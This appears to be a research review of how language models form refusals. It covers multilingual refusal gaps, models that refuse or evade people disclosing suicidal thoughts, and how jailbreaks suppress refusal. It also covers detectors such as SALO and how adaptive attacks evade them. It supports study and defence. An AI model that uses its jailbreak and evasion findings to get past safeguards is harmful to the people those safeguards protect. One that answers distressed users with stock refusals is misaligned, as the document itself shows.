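The refusal itself seems to form near the end of the network. Kompella and Mahajan compared runs in which the model refused with runs in which it answered. The difference vector between the two grew from a length of 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18, although all the vectors at layer 18 are unusually large. It was almost at right angles to the harm direction at every layer, which fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal.

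A gradient-based estimate attributed most of the refusal word's score to layer 18, the last layer. The experts in that layer raised the score, with a contribution of +9.5, and attention lowered it, with a contribution of −8.9.

By this point, the model also uses different experts for English than for the Indian languages. For each layer and language, Kompella and Mahajan listed the ten experts whose use was most strongly correlated with harmfulness. English shared five to seven of its ten with each Indian language at layer 11, but at most two at layer 18. The average overlap, which is the number of experts on both lists divided by the number on either, fell from 0.43 to 0.03, close to the 0.04 expected by chance.

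Kompella and Mahajan call this a candidate mechanism for the gap. They did not test it directly by sending tokens from a Hindi request to the experts that English uses. Differences in routing also can't fully explain the gap, because much of the push towards refusal at layer 18 comes from the shared expert, which processes every token whatever the language.

### What the repairs gained and cost

Kompella and Mahajan tried several ways to make Sarvam-30B refuse harmful requests that it had answered. They measured the side effects using perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. A value of 1 in the last column means no change.

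| Change | Answers turned into refusals | Perplexity relative to normal |
|---|---|---|
| Add the harm direction at layer 10 | 65% | Not measured |
| Halve attention's output in layer 18 | 54% | 1.09 |
| Reduce it to a quarter | 37% | 1.92 |
| Double the experts' output in layer 18 | 50% | 2.16 |
| Triple the shared expert's output | 0% | 23.7 |
| Edit eight selected attention heads | 3% | 1.01 |

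Halving attention's output worked best among the repairs that were also tested on harmless requests, and it made the model refuse only one of 35 of them. The 50% for doubling the experts' output comes from six requests, and those replies were degraded text rather than clear refusals. The researchers tested different repairs on different sets of requests, so small differences between the percentages mean little.

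The perplexity test used English Wikipedia text, so a repair meant for Hindi or Tamil could damage the model's writing in those languages without affecting the result. A successful repair also does not identify the cause of the gap. Attention in the last layer would explain the gap only if it opposed refusal more strongly in Indian languages than in English, and Kompella and Mahajan do not report that comparison.

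Some of the findings recurred in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Late experts pushed towards refusal, attention pushed against it, and the overlap between languages' experts peaked in the middle layers, then fell to chance level. But increasing the experts' output raised the refusal rate by only 24 percentage points, to 59%, before the text became incoherent. The evidence for the steering results, the claim that refusals build up during generation, and the success of halving attention comes only from Sarvam-30B.

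Aziz and colleagues tested a different fix on three models and six low-resource languages. They trained a classifier on the models' internal states, mostly in high-resource languages, and adjusted it using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each target language. They then added the harm direction when the classifier labeled a request harmful and removed it otherwise. Refusals of harmful requests rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, and refusals of harmless ones from 9.9% to 12.7%. Refusals of harmless requests rose more in some cases, such as Sinhala in Qwen2.5, where they went from 11.6% to 25.6%.

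The remaining failures suggest that the cause differs between models. In Gemma, 94% of them were harmful requests that the classifier had labeled harmless. In Qwen, 68% were requests that the classifier had correctly labeled harmful, but the model answered them even with the harm direction added.

### Shared directions and unshared features

An exploratory analysis of Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters suggests that even if languages share a harm direction, they may not share the features that make it up. A researcher translated 200 requests into Japanese, Dutch and Spanish, and tested which sparse autoencoder features were more active when the model refused. One feature predicted refusal in English (coefficient +0.98, p = 0.014) but answering in Japanese (−0.79).

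This is weak evidence from one model. The autoencoder had about 16,000 features, so if all of them could be tested, more than 200 would reach p = 0.014 by chance. Features that passed by chance would often fail in another language. The researcher also judged only the first 30 tokens of each reply, and so could have missed a Japanese refusal that opens with polite phrases. The write-up places the feature in the final layer in one passage and in layer 12 in another. The layer matters because Sarvam-30B's languages had most in common in the middle layers.

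Even so, a shared direction doesn't require shared features. The harm direction is the difference between two average states, and a sparse autoencoder describes each state as a sum of feature vectors. Different features can therefore add up to nearly the same direction.

Suppose one feature responds to threats in English and has the vector (2, 1), while another responds to threats in Hindi and has the vector (2, 0). Each has an activation of 1 on harmful requests in its own language and 0 otherwise. The harm directions are then (2, 1) and (2, 0), with a cosine similarity of 0.89, although the two languages share no harm feature. A later component that reads only the first number receives 2 in both languages.

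The Japanese result also has a milder interpretation. A feature's vector is the same in every language, so only the situations in which the feature was active had changed. Its direct effect on refusal may not have reversed. Steering with the feature on Japanese requests would test this.

Some differences between languages may come from the autoencoder instead of the model. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) argues that autoencoders trained only on English represent English patterns well but patterns specific to other languages weakly or not at all.

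Matching nodes by exact feature would therefore exaggerate the difference between the graphs of an English request and its translation. In the invented example, it would make the Hindi graph look as if it had no harm step. Token positions won't match either, because Balani and Panda found that Qwen2.5 uses about eight tokens of Telugu for each English word.

A researcher could instead add up the contributions of all the features in each graph to the shared harm direction at a middle layer. The totals would show whether the signal was missing, weak or equally strong in the second language. Graphs of a harmless request in both languages would provide a baseline.

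## When refusal is the unsafe response to a suicidal disclosure

The evaluation of the repairs to Sarvam-30B counted each new refusal of a harmful request as a success. That scoring doesn't work when someone tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts. A model should still refuse to explain methods of suicide, but these messages typically express distress rather than ask for dangerous information, and a refusal leaves the person without a response to what they said.

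People turn to chatbots in crises, including suicidal ones. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* surveyed patients at a German psychotherapy clinic. In that survey, 121 of 197 patients said they had used a chatbot in a personal crisis, and about two-thirds of those found it unhelpful. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

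Withdrawing from the conversation also goes against clinical practice. Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, note that asking about suicide in clinical settings does not induce suicidal thoughts and may reduce them. They had 43 therapists and trainees play fictional clients who mentioned one new risk factor, such as hopelessness, in each message. As the risk factors accumulated, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model they tested became less likely to invite the person to keep talking.

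### Separate scores for refusal and risk

*Risk and Refusal* tested eight models on posts from three collections: 1,504 from a Reddit peer-support forum, 1,500 from the social-media dataset SH-Detection, and 243 from X. The first of four prompts asked only for a kind, clear and helpful reply. The second added a label describing the post, the third added a response protocol developed with clinicians, and the fourth added both. The Reddit labels came from a classifier that detects themes such as loneliness, while the other labels were human annotations of self-harm.

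The protocol sets out three levels of concern. At the highest level, the model should state its concern plainly, acknowledge the person's distress, point them to emergency help and a crisis line, encourage them to contact someone they trust, and ask whether they are safe. It should not give general advice. At the lowest level, it should respond with empathy and practical help, and mention suicide only if the post calls for it.

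A second model, GPT-5-nano, scored each reply for refusal and risk without being shown which model or prompt produced it. The broad measure of refusal covers explicit refusals, replies that only refer the person to someone else, and generic sympathy that doesn't address what the person wrote. Suggesting a therapist does not count as a refusal if the reply also engages with the person's situation.

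The risk score uses 29 yes-or-no questions about inattention to distress or danger, stigma, inaccurate information, agreement with harmful beliefs, and overconfidence. A reply is "flagged" if it fails at least one. In *RubRIX*, Goel, Lee and colleagues (2026), who include many of the same researchers, designed the original checklist for replies to dementia caregivers. Human reviewers agreed with its automated judge in about 88% to 95% of cases, but only replies to caregivers were checked. The score also gives a minor omission the same weight as dangerous advice.

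The two scores overlap because a refusal can itself be flagged for inattention, but they often moved in different directions. Each cell below shows the percentage of Reddit posts that the model refused, by the broad measure, then the percentage of replies that were flagged.

| Prompt | Phi-4-mini | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | MedGemma 1.5, 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post only | 21.5 / 49.3 | 12.9 / 55.5 | 0.7 / 63.9 |
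| With label | 18.6 / 59.4 | 1.2 / 71.8 | 0.5 / 62.6 |
| With protocol | 10.7 / 5.2 | 1.4 / 2.6 | 0.3 / 5.0 |
| With both | 0.7 / 3.0 | 0.1 / 2.7 | 0.7 / 3.3 |

Google's medical model MedGemma almost never refused, but it had the highest share of flagged replies among the eight models. A test that measured only refusal would have rated it among the best.

On Reddit posts, adding the label significantly increased flagged replies in four of the eight models and reduced them in none. Part of the increase may come from the prompt, which told the models not to mention the labels explicitly. A model that avoided the subject of suicide for this reason could be flagged for inattention. On posts from X, the label changed the type of problem. In Gemma 3 27B, inattention fell from 11.9% to 6.2% of replies, but inaccurate information rose from 13.6% to 63.2%. The inaccuracies included irrelevant or unreliable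 support resources and inappropriate advice to escalate.

The protocol alone significantly reduced flagged replies in 22 of the 24 combinations of model and collection, and adding the label led to significant reductions in all 24. The protocol also reduced refusals in the models that refused most. Some of the improvement is almost guaranteed, because the protocol instructs the model to address the danger and the checklist penalises replies that miss it. The results show that models can follow these instructions, but not that a person in distress would find the replies helpful.

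### Removing the refusal direction

The researchers then tested whether these refusals depend on the same direction as refusals of harmful requests. They calculated this refusal direction from 255 harmful and 255 harmless instructions, after removing the few harmful ones that mentioned suicide or self-harm.

In Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.1, the two models that refused most, the direction predicted explicit refusals of disclosures with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.93. AUROC is the chance that a random refused post scores higher than a random answered one, so guessing gives 0.5. With the broad measure of refusal, the range was 0.68 to 0.89. Most other models refused too rarely for a good test. In gpt-oss-20b, the AUROC was 0.83 on Reddit and 0.49 on SH-Detection, each based on about 20 refusals.

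To test whether the direction plays a causal role, the researchers ablated it on a set of posts selected so that the model had originally refused half of them. The rates below are therefore higher than in the full collection. Phi-4-mini refused only 35.3% of the Reddit set when it generated new replies, which suggests that many of its refusals were not stable. The table shows its results on that set, with the label also included in the protocol prompt.

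| Run | Explicit refusals | All refusals | Replies naming the risk | Flagged replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post only | 19.7% | 35.3% | 49.8% | 44.7% |
| Refusal direction ablated | 0.5% | 18.6% | 38.4% | 71.4% |
| Random direction ablated | 17.2% | 31.4% | 51.9% | 47.8% |
| Protocol | 0.0% | 1.7% | 100.0% | 2.9% |
| Protocol, refusal component restored | 7.3% | 10.5% | 99.8% | 3.7% |

Ablation nearly eliminated explicit refusals in both models on all three collections. But the share of flagged replies rose in five of the six comparisons and stayed at 21.7% in the sixth, Llama on posts from X. The researchers did not test these changes for significance, but the average number of flags per reply rose significantly in the same five comparisons.

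In some cases, the ablation also seems to have removed the usual wording of a refusal from Phi-4-mini's replies without making the model engage with the person. The share of replies that only referred the person elsewhere or offered generic sympathy, found by subtracting explicit refusals from the total, rose from 15.6% to 18.1% on Reddit and from 6.1% to 14.1% on SH-Detection.

Both models also became less likely to name the risk of suicide or self-harm. If the direction partly represents harm, ablating it may have made the models worse at recognizing danger. The experiment can't separate these effects.

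### Restoring refusals under the protocol

The protocol lowered the amount of the refusal direction in the model's state. For each model and collection, the researchers measured the average drop, then added that amount back while leaving the protocol in the prompt. If the protocol worked only by suppressing refusal, restoring it should have undone the protocol's benefits.

In Phi-4-mini, the change restored some refusals on Reddit, but only 3.7% of replies were flagged, compared with 44.7% without the protocol. The contrast was clearer on SH-Detection, where refusals rose from 18.5% to 47.0%, above the 37.4% without the protocol. Flagged replies there rose from 4.8% to 9.6%, still far below the 35.3% without the protocol. On X, 8.7% of replies were flagged after the change, compared with 26.8% without the protocol.

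Phi-4-mini could therefore refuse more often than before and still give replies with fewer flagged problems. In the SH-Detection test, about 97% of its replies named the risk. The refusal score counts a reply as an explicit refusal even if it also gives a crisis line, so it doesn't distinguish a bare apology from a reply that declines to counsel the person but takes the danger seriously.

In Llama, however, adding the component back under the protocol did not restore refusals in any of the three collections. Subtracting it without the protocol lowered explicit refusals on Reddit from 18.6% to 6.2%, but a random shift of the same size lowered them to 7.7%. The protocol probably reduces Llama's refusals through other changes as well.

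### One graph from several words

These experiments show that a direction can control whether a model refuses in response to a disclosure, but not how the model gets from signs of danger to an evasive reply. The researchers explored this with attribution graphs. The first word of the reply is a particularly poor target for these graphs because "I'm sorry" can begin either a refusal or an expression of sympathy, so they combined graphs for up to ten distinctive content words in each reply.

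For each word, the software gave the model the prompt and the reply up to that point, then traced the word that actually came next. Each node received a rank between 0 and 1, with lower values for more influential nodes. A node missing from a graph received a 1. Its importance in the merged graph was

```
importance = 1 − (average rank over all the chosen words)
```

Suppose a reply has four chosen words. A feature with a rank of 0.2 for every word has an importance of 0.8. Another feature has a rank of 0.04 for one word but is missing from the other three graphs, where it gets a rank of 1, so its average rank is 0.76 and its importance is 0.24. The score is higher for features that matter throughout the reply than for those that matter a lot for one word.

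This also disadvantages features that first become active late in the reply, because they cannot influence earlier words. The software averages edges too, counting missing ones as zero. A positive edge for one word can therefore cancel a negative edge for another, hiding two real effects.

GPT-5-mini then described the features and grouped them into concepts, using a version of the method from *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*. In the original tests, that method found the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 questions about capitals, but its labels were too coarse to capture how the model did arithmetic. For the disclosure study, the researchers kept groups for negation, tone and politeness, which the original method would have discarded. Finally, they matched the concepts across replies to make one graph for each model.

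The graphs covered 20 replies from three small models, and each model showed a different pattern:

- In Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters), concepts for distress and immediate danger appeared alongside hedging and disclaimers, which were present in five of six replies.
- In Llama 3.2 (1 billion), concepts for depression and safety had only weak or indirect links to the output. Forum-style formatting, first-person disclosure and apology were more prominent.
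- In Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion), suicide-related concepts fed concepts for crisis resources, but a largely separate template for a supportive letter shaped the reply.

The patterns suggest that a model can represent danger while other habits determine what it writes. But this part of the study is exploratory, and the graphs come from different models than the ablation experiments. The researchers did not change any features to test their effects. The Qwen graphs are especially indirect because the researchers had no transcoders for Qwen2.5, so they traced its replies through the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3. That model's most likely next word matched the traced word in only 38 of 70 cases.

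The researchers also had no comparison group, since they chose all 20 replies for scoring high on inattention. Hedging and apology might be just as common in attentive replies, in which case they would not explain the failures.

### More than refusal or compliance

A two-way label doesn't separate whether a model provides dangerous help from whether it engages with the person, and it leaves out how well the model engages. *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2026) used an automated judge to rate replies from five models on a five-point scale. GPT-4o mini often apologised, said it couldn't help and recommended a professional. These stock replies typically scored 3. GPT-5 nano more often offered specific crisis resources and simple ways to manage distress, and its replies usually scored higher.

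Some of the worst replies from other models opened with a warning and then gave dangerous information. A classifier that detected only such information would flag these replies but would not recognize that a stock apology is also a weak response.

Not everyone who uses chatbots for support objects to refusals. *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 32 users and 21 mental health professionals. On a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful, users rated example refusals 3.64 on average and professionals rated them 4.07. In interviews, one user said that a referral he had resented at the time was right. Another preferred explicit refusals to gentle redirection because she could tell what was happening. Redirection can hide that a model is holding back, as Claude's wrong multiple-choice answers did.

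Some training methods now target what the reply says instead of whether the model refuses. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes OpenAI's method, which penalises unsafe output by severity and rewards help that stays within safe limits. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the decision to refuse but steers the model towards explaining it and offering alternatives. A kinder refusal can still do harm, and *PsychoSafe* (2026) warns of false reassurance and inadequate support in a crisis. Experts also disagree about what a good reply is. Clinicians who judged replies in sensitive conversations for OpenAI agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time.

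The most useful graph comparison would be between two replies to the same disclosure that both withhold dangerous information, where only one responds to what the person wrote. Comparing refusals with answers would not separate responding to the person from the decision to withhold information. *Risk and Refusal* proposes a similar comparison, using graphs of matched refused and engaged replies at different levels of severity. It then proposes changing the concepts that differ and measuring both refusal and risk.

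## What changes inside models across many kinds of jailbreak

Claude at first answered the disguised bomb request because it had not connected the topic with the request for instructions. Other jailbreaks may work differently. If successful jailbreaks cause similar changes inside the model, software could detect those changes, and a fix for one kind of jailbreak might also stop others. Testing this requires many jailbreaks of many kinds.

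In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) found evidence that different types of jailbreak share a mechanism. They tested 25 types on four chat models. For each type that worked well, they averaged the difference between the model's state on the jailbreak version of a request and its state on the plain version, which gave one vector per type. They then subtracted one of these vectors from the model's state while it responded to successful jailbreaks of various types. Whichever vector they subtracted, no more than 14% of the jailbreaks still succeeded on average, compared with 57% to 71% for a random vector of the same size.

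However, the models presumably refused most of the plain requests and answered the jailbreak versions. Every vector would then include the general difference between answering and refusing, so subtracting any of these vectors would push the model towards refusal regardless of how the jailbreak worked.

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, found evidence that successful jailbreaks differ inside the model from one method to another. They collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts made with 35 methods and trained probes to predict from a model's internal state whether an attempt would succeed. The probes were right at least 70% of the time in all five models, and over 80% in three. When the researchers tested the probes on a method left out of the training data, accuracy often fell below the 50% expected from guessing. Kirch and colleagues note that all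 successful jailbreaks could still share a signature that their probes can't detect.

### Agreement up, refusal down

*JailbreakScope* (He, Wang and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) measures both a model's overall state and its individual components. It tests seven jailbreak strategies on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna 1.5, and on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. All five models are closely related, since Vicuna is a fine-tuned version of Llama.

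To measure the overall state, they trained probes on 200 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless rewording. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the probes were about 99% accurate from around layer 10 onwards. The probes classified most jailbreak prompts as safe in the first ten or so layers. In the last ten, they still classified some strategies as safe but others as harmful. The early results are hard to interpret because the probes were less accurate in those layers. The probes were also trained only on plain requests, so the unusual wording of a jailbreak may have affected their output.

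To study individual components, He and colleagues measured how much each attention head and MLP directly raised the logit of a refusal word, such as "Sorry", relative to that of an agreement word, such as "Sure". In the smaller Llama 2, one head in layer 21 stood out for promoting refusal and one in layer 26 for promoting agreement. The table shows how strongly each of these two heads acted, where 1 is the agreement head's normal strength on safe requests or the refusal head's normal strength on harmful ones.

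| Prompts | Agreement head | Refusal head |
|---|---|---|
| Safe requests | 1.00 | −0.08 |
| Plain harmful requests | −0.02 | 1.00 |
| Demonstration-based jailbreak | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| First rule-based jailbreak | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Second rule-based jailbreak | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Gradient-based jailbreak | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Multi-agent jailbreak | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| First evolutionary jailbreak | 0.02 | 0.76 |
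| Second evolutionary jailbreak | 0.07 | 0.28 |

He and colleagues conclude that all the strategies strengthen agreement and suppress refusal. Agreement does strengthen in all 35 combinations of model and strategy, although the increase is sometimes tiny. But eight combinations are clear exceptions to the claim about refusal, because the refusal head kept at least 98% of its normal strength.

The result is also less surprising than it sounds, because when a model is about to write "Sure", some of its components must be raising the logit of that word. The method counts only direct contributions to the output, so it is biased towards late components and misses earlier ones that recognise harm, such as the heads that the earlier patching study found in Llama 2. He and colleagues did not reverse the changes in the two heads to see whether refusals returned.

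They also found that prompts the probes rated safer tended to shift the two heads further towards agreement, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.79. The reported p-values suggest that each correlation used only about 15 to 30 prompts.

Some replies began with a refusal and then gave the harmful help. The prompts behind these replies scored as more harmful on the probes than other prompts with a similar shift in the heads. In one example, the refusal head was strongly active for the first few words and then faded.

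### Explaining one jailbreak at a time

An average across jailbreaks can describe a pattern that none of them shows. In the table, the multi-agent jailbreak left the refusal head at full strength, while the second evolutionary jailbreak weakened it and barely affected the agreement head. Averaging the two gives 0.53 for the agreement head and 0.64 for the refusal head, which fits neither jailbreak. Restoring the refusal head might stop the second evolutionary jailbreak, but it would do nothing against the multi-agent one.

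In *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) explain each jailbreak separately. Their method, LOCA, takes a request that the model refused and a jailbreak version that it answered, then searches for a small set of internal changes that makes the model refuse the jailbreak version.

Each change affects one sparse autoencoder feature direction at one token. LOCA replaces the amount of that direction in the jailbreak run with the amount in the plain run, leaving the rest of the vector alone. To choose a change, it estimates the effect of each candidate on the mismatch between the two runs' predictions for the first word of the reply:

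```
estimated effect = (slope of the mismatch along the direction)
                   × (plain value − jailbreak value)
```

Suppose the slope is −0.5, the plain value is 3 and the jailbreak value is 1. The change should then reduce the mismatch by 1. LOCA makes the change with the largest estimated reduction, recalculates all the estimates and repeats, up to 20 times.

Kumar and Ahuja used Kirch and colleagues' 10,800 prompts but kept only pairs in the test portion where the model refused the plain request and answered the jailbreak. This left 222 to 438 pairs per model.

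| Model | Average changes needed | Where the changes worked |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 6 to 8 | Early layers |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 9 | From layer 36 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 10 | Layer 22 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 12 | Layer 10 |

The two baselines, adapted from the methods of Lee, Breck and Arditi and of Yeo and colleagues, usually failed to restore a refusal even after 20 changes. Both average slopes over all the tokens and choose every change at once. LOCA did worse in Gemma 2 when Kumar and Ahuja removed its token-by-token estimates and repeated recalculation, which suggests that these two differences explain much of its advantage.

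Success in these tests means the first word of the reply matches the first word of the original refusal. In 10% of the Llama pairs, both replies already began with the same word. Kumar and Ahuja also graded full replies to 50 Llama prompts, and LOCA again stopped more jailbreaks than the baselines.

A short list of changes may restore a refusal without explaining why the jailbreak worked. In one Llama example, LOCA could choose from more than 100,000 features at each of several hundred tokens, or tens of millions of possible changes. With so many options, a search might find a few that produce almost any first word. Running the same search towards an unrelated word would be a useful control.

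The jailbreak and the plain request differ in length, so LOCA has to match each token of the jailbreak to a token of the plain request. Matching the request's tokens at random worked about as well as the more careful methods. Kumar and Ahuja suggest that most tokens in the plain request carry similar safety information. If so, LOCA's changes may add a general signal of harm instead of restoring what the jailbreak removed at a particular word.

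Some of the explanations are easy to understand. For one jailbreak involving illegal firearms, two changes in layer 11 of Llama were enough. One strengthened a feature that responds to harmful requests, and the other weakened one that responds to harmless requests for code. In layer 3, the same jailbreak took five changes. The last strengthened a feature that usually responds to harmless questions, and Kumar and Ahuja think they probably misinterpreted it.

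The layer 11 example combines a suppressed harm feature with an added harmless one. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) found mainly suppression. The top 25 features it selected were all weaker in the jailbreak versions of requests, and only six were active in any jailbreak example used for training. Either change could alter the strength of paths in a graph, an effect Wagle and colleagues measured as rerouting. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) tries to find the features missing from such a graph by looking for ones that should respond to a harmful prompt but are suppressed.

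### Signs of refusal before the end of the prompt

Many studies of refusal measure the model's state at the end of the prompt, where a jailbreak may already have weakened the refusal signal. In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for earlier signs of refusal. They used pairs of requests that differ in one key word, such as "bomb" and "cake". At each layer and token, they patched states from the harmful run into the harmless one and recorded where this caused a refusal.

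Across 40 pairs, patching the harmful word caused refusals from the early layers onwards. At the next token, patching had little effect in the early layers but a strong one in the middle layers. The effect weakened over the following tokens and partly recovered at the last one. Hu and colleagues call this pattern a refusal trajectory. In a separate test with 160 pairs, patching the token after the harmful word in a small Llama model caused refusals in just over 60% of cases at best, compared with about 30% for the last token.

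The researchers argue that a jailbreak can suppress the final signal without erasing the earlier ones. Because each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it, text added after a request cannot change the states already computed for that request. This argument doesn't cover jailbreaks that reword the request or put other text before it. The tracing used plain requests, so the evidence that the earlier signals persist in jailbreaks comes mainly from a detector the researchers built.

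### A detector that reads every token

The detector, SALO, is a small neural network that reads the model's internal states at every token in a window of about ten layers. It looks for patterns that span three neighbouring layers and two, three or five neighbouring tokens, and keeps only the strongest match for each pattern. Hu and colleagues trained it on about 5,500 harmful and harmless prompts, after removing those labelled as jailbreaks so that the jailbreaks in the test would be new to it.

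They set the threshold so that SALO flagged 10% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a test set consisting mostly of harmless prompts that look harmful. Each cell below shows the percentage of prompts SALO detected, then the percentage a linear probe detected at the same false alarm rate.

| Prompts | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Mistral, 7 billion | Llama 3.1, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 99.0 / 99.0 | 99.0 / 98.7 | 98.3 / 93.4 |
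| Prefilling jailbreaks | 99.4 / 96.5 | 99.4 / 68.1 | 98.8 / 87.3 |
| Gradient-based jailbreaks | 88.3 / 82.9 | 96.5 / 71.0 | 85.4 / 64.2 |
| Evolutionary jailbreaks | 98.8 / 99.2 | 98.8 / 32.0 | 100.0 / 98.8 |

SALO's advantage is large in Mistral and small in Qwen. According to the paper's text, SALO beat the linear probe by up to 75% on gradient-based jailbreaks, but its largest lead in the paper's table is 25.5 percentage points. SALO and the probe were about equally good at separating harmful from harmless prompts in XSTest.

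Hu and colleagues also tested a refusal direction measured at the last token. It detected almost none of the gradient-based jailbreaks in Qwen and Llama, as expected if those jailbreaks suppress the signal at that token. But it also detected only 13% of plain harmful requests in Llama and 50% in Qwen, so the threshold from XSTest may have been too high.

SALO's success is weaker evidence for a trajectory than it appears. A simpler version, which examined each layer and token separately, did slightly better on plain requests and prefilling jailbreaks in Llama. It still detected 80.0% of gradient-based jailbreaks, compared with 85.4% for SALO, and 98% of evolutionary ones, compared with 100%. Averaging the matches over the whole prompt cut detection of evolutionary jailbreaks to zero. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from finding a strong signal anywhere in the prompt. That signal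 could represent a harmful subject just as well as the start of a refusal.

A false alarm rate of 10% would be too high for most chatbots. Hu and colleagues expect far fewer false alarms in ordinary use, because most harmless requests look less suspicious than those in XSTest, but they did not measure this.

SALO was tested against an attacker who knew how it worked and searched for prompts that would lower its score. On 70 harmful requests to Qwen, detection fell from 98.6% with ordinary gradient-based jailbreaks to 84.3% with this attack. The share of prompts that produced harmful answers also fell, from 25.7% to 7%, because prompts that evaded SALO often no longer made sense as harmful requests. With each type of attack, only one prompt both avoided detection and got a harmful answer.

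The attacker used only one search method, with 50 steps per prompt, so a more persistent attacker might do better. A different detector, a probe tested in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts but none of 300 prompts from an adaptive attack.

Developers have also tested simple probes on commercial models. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Anthropic's linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4 was nearly as robust as separate classifier models and tended to make different mistakes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that probes could match language-model classifiers with a fraction of the compute. No method it tested was best on every kind of new data, and every method missed at least 1% of existing jailbreaks.

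### Detecting harm is different from predicting success

A detector that recognises most harmful prompts can still miss the jailbreaks that succeed. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested 100 harmful requests in jailbreak form on Llama 3.1, and 27 succeeded. They scored each prompt with a detector trained to recognise harm from the model's attention patterns. A random successful jailbreak scored higher than a random failed one only 22% of the time.

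With the threshold set for about 5% false alarms, the detector blocked 42.5% of the failed jailbreaks but only 14.8% of the successful ones. Failed jailbreaks scored higher than successful ones less consistently with other models and stronger attacks. The ranking was sometimes close to chance but never clearly reversed.

This matters for SALO because its detection rates include jailbreaks that would have failed anyway. Without any detector, only 11.7% of the gradient-based prompts succeeded against Llama. SALO missed 14.6% of the prompts, which could include every successful one. The smaller Qwen test is more reassuring. The ordinary gradient-based jailbreaks produced harmful answers to 18 of the 70 requests, and SALO flagged all but one of those.

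Luo and colleagues also trained a classifier on the same internal measurements to predict jailbreak success instead of harm. It ranked a successful jailbreak above a failed one 93% of the time, compared with 87.5% for a family of jailbreaks left out of its training and 72.5% for a more varied collection. The model's state before it replies therefore contains information about whether a jailbreak will work, but a detector trained only to recognise harm may not use it.

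## How far a graph comparison can support a safety claim

Researchers can check a jailbreak detector by counting the jailbreaks it misses. Comparing two attribution graphs leads to a claim about how the model works, which is harder to check. The table lists the main claims a researcher might make, from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The graphs of a refusal and a harmful answer differ | A larger difference than between two refusals of the same request in different words |
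| The difference predicts the outcome | Correct predictions on prompts that played no part in finding it |
| Changing it changes the outcome | An intervention in the original model, with a control of similar size |
| The model normally uses it | Interventions that stay within the values found on ordinary prompts |
| It holds for new prompts | The same interventions on other topics, wordings and kinds of jailbreak |
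| No other route leads to harm | A proof, or a search that covers every possible prompt |

Most researchers have stopped in the middle of this list. Wagle and colleagues found a difference that predicted jailbreak success in 30 pairs, but their interventions restored no refusals. Activating the bomb-making features made Claude refuse the disguised request, but only at ten times the level those features reached later in the reply.

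The order is not strict. For example, a feature may cause refusals whenever someone amplifies it and still be useless for prediction if it is never active on the prompts people send.

### Showing that the model uses a difference

Che and Li separate four claims about a feature: that it tracks a concept (association), that editing it changes behaviour (control), that its natural values are enough to reproduce the behaviour (sufficiency), and that the model's own computation depends on it (use). They test the last two on matched prompts. Applied to refusal, with one prompt of each pair refused and the other answered, the measures are:

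```
gap          = refusal rate on refused prompts − refusal rate on answered prompts
installation = rise in refusals after copying the feature's value from refused to answered prompts / gap
removal      = fall in refusals after copying it the other way / gap
rescue       = refusals regained by restoring the feature / refusals lost to an earlier edit
```

Suppose a model refuses 90% of the prompts in one set and 10% in the other, a gap of 80 points. If installing the feature raises the 10% to 30%, the installation score is 20/80, or 25%. If removing the feature lowers the 90% to 50%, the removal score is 40/80, or 50%. To test rescue, the researcher disrupts an earlier layer, which lowers the 90% to 20%, a drop of 70 points, and then restores only the feature. If refusals return to 62%, the rescue score is 42/70, or 60%.

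Che and Li measure sufficiency by installation, and use by the larger of removal and rescue. They take the larger because either test can miss a real cause, as with the AND and OR gates described earlier.

Features with the same label can score very differently on these tests. Che and Li calculated a direction separating familiar from unfamiliar names in two models. In Llama 3.1, installation had a strong effect, but removal and rescue had weak ones. In Gemma 2, removal had the strongest effect and the other two had weak ones. A researcher who ran only one of the tests could have reached opposite conclusions about the two models.

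In a small Pythia model, a set of 147 features for matching a verb to a singular or plural subject passed, with high scores on both sufficiency and use. But the scores depended on how the researchers set the features. One method added each feature's output vector to the residual stream in the required amount. The other adjusted the stream until the autoencoder produced the requested feature values. This matched the values more closely but gave lower scores. Later layers take the residual stream as input, not the autoencoder's feature values, and the two methods changed the stream differently.

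A graph comparison that shows only that a feature was active in one run and inactive in the other still needs a swap test before it can support a safety claim. The test replaces the feature's value in one run with the value it naturally took in the other, and the result applies only to that way of making the swap. A weak effect is limited evidence that the feature is unimportant, since it could still matter in a way the test did not reach.

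### From tested prompts to all prompts

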